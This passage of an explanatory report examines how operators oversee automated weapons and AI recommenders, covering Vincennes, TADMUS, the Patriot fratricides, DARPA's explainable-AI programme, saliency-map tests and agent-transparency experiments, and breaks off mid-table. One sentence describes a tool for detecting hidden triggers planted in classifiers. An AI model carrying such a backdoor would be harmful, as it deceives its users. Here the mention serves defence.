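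The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. US Department of Defense investigators concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and this one had ignored repeated warnings. He added that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that nobody had ever advertised that it could. Crowe's objection is fair, because a correct altitude would have removed one of the captain's reasons to fire but left several others.

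Crowe and Fogarty still asked for changes to the displays. Fogarty wanted an option to show height on the large screens and an IFF unit that followed the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the word "ascending" or "descending" next to a contact, and a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe had at first repeated the crew's account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he announced after the shootdown that the plane had been diving and outside its normal corridor, but the tapes contradicted both claims.

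### The TADMUS display

The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). One part of it produced a prototype decision support system for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who together decide whether to fire. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe the system's design and a test of it in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*.

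The researchers began by studying how officers assess a contact. In 87% of the exchanges of information that went into an assessment, officers were matching what they saw to something familiar. In 12% they were building a story to explain facts that did not fit together. The team then watched experienced officers use the Navy's existing displays in simulated missions close to shore, and recorded mistakes much like those on Vincennes. Officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one, and kept their first assessment of a contact whatever they learned later. (On Vincennes, too, an operator had briefly called up the airliner's old track number, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away.)

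The designers built the display to show evidence rather than give orders. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, distinguish a command display, which gives an instruction without the reasons, from a status display, which presents the reasons. They cite earlier research in which people with status displays understood the state of a system more accurately. An officer who sees only the word "engage" has to reconstruct the case for firing, because the stakes are too high to act without one. Officers who had tried early versions also wanted access to the raw data, so the prototype kept it available.

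The prototype had six windows. One plotted the selected contact's height and distance over time, along with the weapon ranges of both the contact and the ship, so that nobody had to remember earlier numbers. Another showed the ship's planned responses as bars along a distance scale, to indicate when each action would still be useful. The other four summarised the contact's current data, compared it with typical values for threats and non-threats, ranked all contacts by urgency, and showed the basis for the system's assessment. A revised version had an arrow beside each height figure to show whether the contact was climbing, level or descending, which is close to what Crowe had asked for.

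The "basis for assessment" window was the most original of these. For a possible conclusion about a contact, such as "threat", it listed the evidence for and against, the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it, and what was unknown. Officers could switch to the rival conclusion and see the same facts rearranged. The designers wanted to counter confirmation bias, the habit of noticing mainly what fits a belief one already holds. They also hoped that listing the assumptions would prompt officers to act. For example, if "threat" depended on the aircraft carrying a weapon, the captain could send a friendly aircraft to look.

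For Flight 655, such a window might have contained the following entries, all drawn from facts in the Vincennes inquiry.

| Conclusion: threat | Entries |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | Flying towards the ship; took off from an airfield with fighters; no answer to warnings; one Mode II reply |
| Evidence against | Climbing steadily; civilian code on every other check; inside an airway; no fighter radar detected |
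| Assumptions | The fighter has its radar off; it carries a weapon that can hit a ship; the civilian code is a disguise |

An officer who read this table would at least have seen the word "climbing" before firing. But the table does not show how much weight each entry deserves, and Rogers might have read it and fired anyway. The false Mode II reply would also have been listed as evidence of a threat, appearing as reliable as the aircraft's course. To reveal that error, the window would have needed another line stating that the reply came from the control unit and was not in the central record.

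To test the prototype, Morrison and colleagues recruited eight teams of expert naval officers. Each team ran four scenarios in a simulator, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, making 16 runs of each kind. The researchers varied the order of scenarios and displays so that practice would not favour either condition. All the scenarios were peacekeeping missions with little time, many contacts and many aircraft whose intentions were unclear. Every team trained on both set-ups and completed two practice runs beforehand.

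Teams using the prototype exchanged significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers noted once a minute what the officers were looking at, and found them using the new displays 66% of the time.

These results are encouraging, and they are more relevant than most laboratory work with students because the participants were real experts. They are much weaker evidence about the evidence window, because the researchers lacked the resources to measure each window separately. The window that compared a contact with typical values proved unpopular, and the designers dropped it from the next version, so the overall gain can't be credited evenly to all six windows. The teams also had the old displays as well as the new ones. Defending the ship faster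 against real threats is a different skill from holding fire when an airliner looks like a threat, and a display could improve the first without changing the second.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, its crews destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a board of inquiry's findings. As the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight path matched the rules Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The rules were very broad because they covered many different missiles from around the world. The board thought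 they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the anti-radiation missile had been real.

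Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have been the independent check. The Patriot battery's equipment for sending the encrypted signal, Mode 4, was working. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a failed power supply, and no warning light alerted the crew. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have responded in either mode.

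Data from other radars could have helped, but the battery had almost no access to it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked a wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft returning home. They had only a symbol on the display and no transponder reply, which was consistent with either a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

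*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that, in the US military's own inquiry, US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the causes.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add a human check, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s. Batteries left the engagement software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the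 officer in charge at battalion level, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once, and one launched an interceptor. There was no ballistic missile to hit, so the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

An Army board wanted to reprimand the director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

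The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's record across the whole campaign. Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links between air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's displays, software and operating rules suited a heavy missile attack, in which operators have no time to do anything but trust the software. In Iraq, by contrast, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

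These figures explain how a system can be right about nearly every aircraft and still be dangerous. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 sorties. But with only nine real missiles to engage, those two mistakes made up a large share of all engagements:

2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. A crew's trust in a "missile" symbol should therefore depend on both the software's test results and how many missiles are likely to be in the sky. The Army had trained its crews to trust the symbol regardless, which teaches automation bias.

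### Where a better display helps

The correct altitude of Flight 655 was on a console within arm's reach of the man who passed on the wrong one. Putting altitude on the large screen with an arrow beside it would have dealt with that error, though it might not have changed the captain's mind.

The battery crew that shot down the Tornado had no console that identified the aircraft correctly. A bigger or clearer symbol would have made the wrong classification easier to see. Even a faithful explanation, such as "descending path, heading for battery, no IFF reply", would have seemed to confirm that the aircraft was a missile.

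An evidence window like the Navy's could have helped a little more, because it also listed assumptions and unknowns. The entry "no IFF reply" is evidence against an aircraft only if the battery has asked in every mode and the transponder works. A line reading "Mode 1 not checked: codes missing" would have shown the crew that their one independent test was incomplete. They still could not have identified the Tornado without a working transponder, loaded codes or a link to another radar, and they could not have arranged any of these in a minute.

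The F/A-18 case differs because the dangerous misunderstanding was about what the machine would do next. A warning that launchers would fire as soon as they were ready could have stopped the order. Such a warning would resemble Directive 3000.09's example of an understandable interface. The false track would still have been on the screen, but the director would have had the second look his commanders wanted him to have.

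### Training and expertise

Hawley puts most of the blame on how the Army prepared and used its crews. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit by accident. The mode gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement, and the first official guidance was not to use it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic mode while cutting training and putting less experienced people at the consoles. Hawley had set out the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him it had predicted everything.

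He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, however many people sit at the controls. Drills had taught crews to carry out procedures, but they needed practice with difficult cases in which the system was wrong. He criticises the design of the all-or-nothing automatic mode, but he suspects that technology "may be the easiest of all to address" and writes far more about crews and organisations than about screens. He does not say outright that training matters more than the interface.

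Much of the evidence supports him. The British board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but on generic threats and not on false alarms. A more expert crew might have known that a jet coming in to land could match the rules for classifying a missile, and an expert tactical director would have remembered what automatic mode did. On Vincennes, the officer who should have provided a second check on air reports was inexperienced, and Crist thought this had weakened the team.

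Vincennes also provides the best evidence against relying too heavily on expertise. The captain's air-defence adviser was fully qualified and had served on the ship for five years, but he still didn't look at the number in front of him. The investigators rated the ship's training as adequate and its equipment as excellent. An experienced officer under such pressure trusts his colleagues because they have usually been right. If the large screen had shown whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, the adviser might have noticed without having to decide to check. The naval officers who lost track of contacts in the TADMUS baseline tests were experienced too.

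Hawley's account is also an insider's history, written by someone who had warned the Army and been ignored. It doesn't compare well-trained and poorly trained crews on the same cases, so it can't show how much difference better training would have made. He admits he is unsure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system, because people are bad at staying alert through long, uneventful shifts, and more training may not fix that.

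In practice, training and display probably depend on each other. Operators who doubt a symbol need evidence to check it against, but showing them counter-evidence doesn't help if they have learned not to doubt. The Defense Science Board asked for changes to software, displays and training together, and the later stages of TADMUS studied training and displays in combination. Better training and displays would not, however, have fixed the problem of the missing IFF codes.

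After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each decision then had an outside check, but the check often took longer than a ballistic missile allows. No more missiles came, so the effect of this delay is unknown. The Army later changed its courses to teach trainees to query the system and look for evidence against its classifications, but it did not make the courses much longer. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents were still occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

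## DARPA's explainable AI programme

The Navy's evidence window could list reasons for and against a threat because its designers knew which facts mattered to an assessment. Nobody writes a list of such facts for a neural network. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the network's outputs match its examples, and an officer can't read those numbers as reasons. In May 2017 the US defence research agency, DARPA, began a four-year programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) to address this problem. Its manager, David Gunning, had presented the plan to prospective bidders in August 2016, in slides titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

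### Two users and eleven teams

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes two kinds of user DARPA had in mind. One is an intelligence analyst whose software searches large collections of images, video and text and recommends items. The software raises many false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which items to report as evidence and which to pursue. The other is an operator who sends autonomous vehicles or drones on missions. The analyst needs to check a particular output, whereas the operator mostly needs to learn from past missions which tasks to delegate next time.

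DARPA defined explainable AI as systems that could explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and give the user an idea of how they would behave in future. Eleven teams each built a model and an interface to explain it. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

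The teams followed three broad strategies:

- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or trains another network to produce explanations.
- Interpretable models replace the network with something whose structure people can follow, such as a model of causes and effects.
- Model induction leaves the original model alone, experiments with its inputs, and infers from the outputs what influences it.

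DARPA expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because the most accurate techniques tended to be the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha graphed this trade-off but called the graph "notional", meaning that it did not plot measurements. Model induction avoids the trade-off because the user keeps the accurate model, but the explanation is only an approximation, and someone has to find out how faithful it is.

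### How RISE makes a heatmap

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) is a good example of model induction. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) developed it at Boston University with some DARPA funding. RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records the classifier's score for a label each time. If the score tends to be high when a certain pixel is visible, RISE marks that pixel as important. It needs no access to the inside of the model, so an army could use it on a product whose supplier keeps the model secret.

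The importance of a pixel is approximately

S(λ) = (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where the sum runs over all the masks, from i = 1 to N, and

- I is the image, and λ is the position of one pixel in it
- Mᵢ is mask number i, which has a value for every pixel: 1 leaves the pixel visible and 0 blacks it out
- Mᵢ(λ) is the value of that mask at pixel λ
- I ⊙ Mᵢ is the masked image, in which the computer has multiplied each pixel by its mask value
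- f is the classifier's score for the chosen label, such as "battle tank"
- N is the number of masks
- E[M] is the average mask value, or the share of masks in which a typical pixel is visible

The sum adds the scores from the masks that leave λ visible, and N · E[M] is the expected number of such masks. S(λ) is therefore roughly the average score when that pixel is visible.

An invented photograph has three patches: a vehicle, a building and the sky. Each patch is visible under two of four masks, so N = 4, E[M] = 0.5 and N · E[M] = 2.

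| Mask | Vehicle | Building | Sky | Score for "battle tank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visible | Visible | Hidden | 0.9 |
| 2 | Visible | Hidden | Visible | 0.3 |
| 3 | Hidden | Visible | Visible | 0.7 |
| 4 | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | 0.1 |

The three values are

S(vehicle) = (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6

S(building) = (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8

S(sky) = (0.3 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.5

The average of all four scores is also 0.5, so showing the sky made no difference. The building is the hottest patch, so an analyst would learn that the label depended more on the building than on the vehicle, perhaps because many tanks in the training pictures stood beside similar buildings. The label "battle tank" is then weak evidence that this vehicle is a tank, and the analyst has good reason to ask for another picture.

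Petsiuk and colleagues built their masks from a coarse grid, because hiding single pixels can make a classifier's score jump erratically and the number of possible masks is enormous. They hid each cell of a 7 by 7 grid with a probability of one half, then stretched the grid smoothly over the image and shifted it by a random amount. For one of their two classifiers they used 8,000 masks, so they had to run the classifier 8,000 times to explain one label. They acknowledged that this takes a lot of computing and that the maps are sometimes noisy.

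In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' test photographs, which shows a flock of sheep, the classifier also reported a cow. The heatmap for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and they suggested that the training data had contained few black sheep. This helps an engineer, who can add more pictures of black sheep to the training data. But the heatmap does not show that "cow" is wrong; a reader knows that only because the animal is plainly a sheep.

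The map also does not show how parts of the picture combine to affect the score. Suppose that one classifier gives a score of 0.9 only if both the vehicle and the building are visible, and another gives 0.9 if either is visible. Otherwise, each gives 0.1. The average scores over all eight possible masks are as follows.

| | S(vehicle) | S(building) | S(sky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
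| Needs either | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In both rows the vehicle and the building are 0.2 above the sky. If the display scales its colours from the lowest value to the highest, the two heatmaps look identical, even though removing the building would change the label in only one case. RISE explains the score for a label that somebody has chosen, so it also does not prompt the analyst to look for a bus that the classifier missed.

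### After-action review for an autonomous agent

A heatmap of a single image is less useful for understanding an autonomous agent, which makes a long series of connected decisions. A team at Oregon State University studied agents that play strategy games. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 124 people watched an agent make 14 decisions about where to attack and tried to predict each one. One group saw heatmaps, one saw bars showing the reward the agent expected from each option, one saw both and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent's workings significantly better than the group that saw neither. In every group, prediction accuracy varied widely between decisions and showed no sign of improving with practice.

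The researchers came to think that people needed a procedure for using explanations. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to review an exercise with the soldiers who took part. In the AI version, a facilitator explains the rules and the agent's goal. For each decision, the reviewer says what should happen next, watches what happens, works out why, and writes down what they have learned. At the end, the reviewer draws lessons from all the decisions. Asking for a prediction before showing the agent's choice encourages people to question that choice instead of simply accepting it.

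In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the review procedure on 65 people who had played strategy games but had never studied AI. A coin toss decided who would use the procedure. Everyone saw the same diagram of the agent's planning, which showed the moves it had considered, the positions it predicted would follow and its estimated chance of winning. The diagram contained ten known errors. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would gain two new fighters of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them and each building makes one per round.

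| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real errors | 18% | 12% |

The procedure nearly tripled the share of errors found, without changing the explanation. But its users still missed about three-quarters of the errors, and most of their reports were false alarms. They could spend up to 40 minutes on each of two decisions, and they knew from the start that the agent would lose. Such a review could help an operator decide what to delegate on the next mission, but there would be no time for it during an engagement. The review group also had to answer more questions and finish each row of the diagram before starting another, so the experiment can't show which part of the procedure helped.

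*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a more recent tool that replays a mission from the person's and the agent's viewpoints side by side. A language model answers questions about why the agent acted as it did. The model relies on a document about how the agent works, so mistakes or gaps in the document are likely to reappear in the answers.

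### What the user studies measured and found

DARPA judged explanations by their effect on people. Gunning and Aha list measures of whether users found an explanation clear and useful, whether they could predict the system's behaviour in new situations, how well they did their task, and whether they knew when to trust the system. DARPA planned to compare a system that gave explanations with the same system without them, with a version that gave partial explanations, and with the best ordinary system. Comparing the system with and without explanations isolates their effect. Comparing it with an ordinary system shows whether making the model explainable has reduced its accuracy.

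Users can be better at predicting a system's answers than at doing the task themselves. In *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), Matt Turek, a later manager of the programme, described a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images. Radiologists saw examples that an algorithm had picked to teach them how the software classified images. Turek reported that they could then predict the software's answer better than they could identify the condition. Being able to predict a system's answers is useful to someone testing it, but an analyst who can predict that a classifier will output "battle tank" still has to find out whether the vehicle is one.

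Turek counted about 12,700 participants across the programme's user studies and reported several general findings. People preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need the help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

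The finding about wrong answers matters most for human control, but Turek's summary gives no figure for the size of the effect. About 10,800 of the participants worked unsupervised, for example through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and few were probably analysts or drone operators.

Some teams were less positive. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, found that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems, and that these models were often hard to correct. They also found that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and hard to explain.

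Researchers have not settled how to measure whether explanations of AI work. In a study with 69 participants, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the traditional ways of scoring people's predictions of an AI's behaviour can produce misleading results. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that papers on explainable AI often make claims about people without testing the explanations on human participants. Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* that specialists at a 2025 seminar were still calling for standard measures.

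### Whether heatmaps depend on the model

User studies can't establish that a heatmap is faithful, because people may find an inaccurate explanation helpful or convincing. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed two automatic tests. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with the hottest. If the map is faithful, the classifier's score should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the hottest pixels first, which should make the score rise quickly if the map is faithful. The result of each test is the area under the curve of scores.

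They compared RISE with Grad-CAM, a widely used method that relies on gradients, which measure how much the score would change after small changes inside the network. RISE did modestly better on one classifier. Its deletion result was 0.108 against 0.123 for Grad-CAM (lower is better), and its insertion result was 0.727 against 0.677 (higher is better). The tests work by hiding pixels, as RISE does, which may give it an advantage.

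In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Random weights contain no learned information about the objects in a picture, so a heatmap that explained the trained network should change a great deal.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the score back to the pixels, stayed almost the same. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also barely changed. The maps from both guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and needs no training. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which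 the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the objects.

A map of this kind could easily mislead an analyst. An untrained network might produce nearly the same crisp outline of a turret and tracks as a trained one, so the outline is not good evidence that the classifier has recognised a tank. RISE is less prone to this problem because its map is calculated entirely from the classifier's scores and changes when they do, although the map may still be unfaithful to the classifier in some details.

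Defenders of heatmaps replied that good methods can fail the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, review earlier replies and add their own. One earlier reply concerned Integrated Gradients, which marks some pixels as evidence for a label and others as evidence against it. The method appeared to fail the test when researchers ignored that difference and passed when they kept it. Other researchers found that the same method could do well or badly depending on the model and the task.

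Binder and colleagues' own arguments concern how to interpret a changed or unchanged map. The usual score for comparing two maps depends partly on how far they vary together. Two maps of random noise hardly vary together, so a useless method that produces noise gets an excellent result. If only the upper layers of a network are random, the lower layers still respond to some features and not others. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In some networks, connections that skip a layer carry so much of the signal that randomising the layer barely changes the output. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the network's score, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients.

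These are strong reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They are a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation, because Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps stayed the same even after they had randomised every layer of the model. Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a good method should be sensitive to what a model has learned. A buyer can reasonably treat a failed test as a warning that needs explaining, but should give little weight to a pass.

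Later work has applied the randomisation tests to object detectors, which locate several objects in an image and are closer to what a drone analyst uses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) treats passing these tests as a minimum requirement for any heatmap method.

### What the 2026 research adds

The results of deletion tests depend heavily on how the tester removes pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven heatmap methods on a breast-scan classifier. When they replaced parts of a scan with black, the best method had a deletion result of 0.346 and a random ordering had 0.355. When they made the network leave those parts out of its calculations, the gap was much wider, at 0.336 against 0.512. Black patches make a scan unlike anything the network saw in training, which probably lowers its score whatever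 the patches cover. The ranking of the leading methods also changed depending on how pixels were removed.

This result comes from one classifier, which was right only 57% of the time. But RISE's original deletion test also replaced pixels with a constant value, so its small lead over Grad-CAM deserves the same caution. Poolpol and colleagues also found that most maps highlighted the tumour in malignant cases, although the methods differed considerably in faithfulness, so a map can highlight the area an expert would examine and still poorly reflect what the network used.

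These tests have no known correct answer to check against, because nobody knows independently which evidence a network relied on. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes this point about comparing heatmaps with boxes that people have drawn around objects. If a classifier recognises tanks by the buildings beside them, a faithful heatmap will highlight areas outside the box and score lower as a result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent.

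Careful researchers now combine tests. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), for example, reports deletion and insertion results on 200 images, compares them with a random ordering, and also reports a weight-randomisation check. If a supplier describes a heatmap as faithful, a defence buyer could ask for the same tests and ask how the testers removed the pixels.

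### From the programme to defence systems

The programme's clearest route into the Pentagon was through Kitware, an American software company on one of the eleven teams. In a one-year follow-on project, Kitware built the first version of the Explainable AI Toolkit, a free collection of software that includes heatmap methods. The toolkit then became part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a Pentagon project that makes tools for testing AI models. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) announced a further $2.2 million for this work and a related toolkit that alters images to imitate difficult conditions.

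Kitware planned to use the two toolkits together. An engineer might add haze to a picture of a tank and see whether the highlighted area of the heatmap moves from the tank to a building beside it. If it does, the engineer has a clue to why the classifier fails in haze, and can retrain it before anyone relies on it. This helps the engineer, but DARPA had other people in mind. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for xaitk-saliency, the toolkit's heatmap software, lists its audience as data scientists, researchers and software engineers.

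Two results that Turek highlighted were also mainly for developers, which fits Wood's view of explanations as tools for engineers. One technique compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the classifier used in training, and raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% in telling similar aircraft apart. Another tool helps a person detect whether an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that makes a classifier fail. People using it did better than the automated detectors of 2020 alone.

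There is no public evidence that a fielded targeting system has displayed an explanation from the programme, though such use could be secret. But in November 2024, more than three years after the programme ended, Kitware still described moving its tools into "more operational environments" as a goal. On a later page, *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance*, the company presents the toolkit as a way to test and monitor models.

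## Experiments with displays that show an agent's reasoning

In 2014, three years before DARPA's programme began, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published a model for making planning software easier to supervise. Their typical user is one person in charge of several uncrewed vehicles, and the software recommends which to send and by what route. They call the software an agent, a general term for a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and acts, or proposes actions, to reach a goal. Such a planner weighs factors people can name, such as speed, fuel and sensor range, so a display can list them. The researchers could therefore concentrate on whether seeing the reasons makes people better at refusing bad plans.

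### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from a theory of situation awareness, which is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. Its author, the engineer Mica Endsley, divides this knowledge into perceiving things, understanding what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues matched each part with information that a display should provide about the agent:

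- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal, including limits such as fuel, terrain and no-fly zones.
- Level 3 covers the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both.

In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one below it, but the levels of a display are more independent. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, Bhaskara (2017) pointed out that nobody had tested this suggestion.

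Chen and colleagues applied the model to IMPACT, a prototype American control station from which one person directs vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. The operator calls a "play", a template for a common task, and the software chooses vehicles and routes. For level 2, they proposed drawing a vehicle's icon larger the sooner it could arrive, and using the icon's opacity to show how well its equipment suited the task. An operator could then quickly see why the planner had not chosen the nearest vehicle. For level 3, they suggested a colour-coded list of how reliable each input was, because a plan that depends on an old weather report may no longer work.

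Chen and colleagues argue that a good display should make people trust an unreliable planner less, so the model is not meant to increase trust.

Bhaskara quotes screen text from an experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016). The text shows how a single recommendation expands from one transparency level to the next. The planner proposes to search for a man using a drone called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther.

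| Level | What the operator learns | Content for this plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The proposal | Send Hawk and Panther |
| 2 | The reasons | Hawk is the fastest drone, Panther can avoid pedestrians, and both can search in poor visibility |
| 3, prediction | The expected result | Hawk arrives first, and Panther moves quickly along the base road |
| 3, uncertainty | What is in doubt | Nobody knows how long the search will take, and the plan assumes that it will be short |

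The last row resembles the list of assumptions in the Navy's 1990s evidence display. An operator who has just heard that the man is hiding can see that the plan's assumption is probably wrong.

### The first IMPACT experiment

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the levels in a simplified simulation of IMPACT. The planner was a stand-in that the researchers controlled. College students each commanded two aerial, two ground and two surface vehicles. For every mission, the planner recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup, and the student chose between them.

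Before a mission, the student received four messages containing patrol reports, news about the vehicles or instructions from the commander. Two of the four mattered to the choice. The planner lacked some of this information, so in three of every eight missions Plan A was wrong and the student should have switched to Plan B.

Every student completed 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. The simplest display showed only the plan. The second added reasons, as text and as a wheel whose wedges varied in size and colour to represent factors such as speed and coverage. The third also marked uncertainty by making a wedge or a vehicle icon transparent and adding a line such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

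Bhaskara reports the rates for the two fuller displays and the size of each improvement, from which the rates for the simplest display follow.

| Display | Correct Plan A accepted | Wrong Plan A refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing reasons helped students accept good plans and refuse bad ones. Also showing uncertainty made almost no difference to how often they accepted good plans, but it raised the refusal rate for bad ones by another 14 percentage points.

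A student who accepted Plan A every time would have been right in 62.5% of the missions. With the plan-only display, the students were right in about 68%, so their judgement added little to the planner's. With the fullest display they were right in about 86%.

Mercado and colleagues found no significant increase in response time or in workload, which they measured both objectively and with a questionnaire. The students' trust in the planner's suggestions rose with the amount of information, even though they rejected more of the incorrect ones.

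Showing reasons may help because operators can compare them with their own information. In a hypothetical case, the commander has just sent a message asking for a quiet approach, but the planner recommends the fastest boat. An operator who sees only the boat's name has to work out what is wrong with it. The conflict is much easier to notice if the display shows that speed counted most. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this research, gives a similar explanation, using the example of an operator who learns from intelligence reports that one of the planner's constraints no longer matters.

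### Measuring reliance with d′

The results combine two kinds of correct decision, and a single figure for accuracy can hide a change in either. Sensitivity, the signal-detection measure of how well people tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, avoids this. Psychologists write it as d′, pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here a hit is refusing a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm is refusing a correct one. Someone who refuses 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones has

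d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

If the hit rate rises to 80% while false alarms stay at 10%, d′ rises to about 2.1.

In Mercado's experiment, the false-alarm rate is the share of correct plans that students did not accept. The group averages then give the following values.

| Display | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 55% | 24% | 0.8 |
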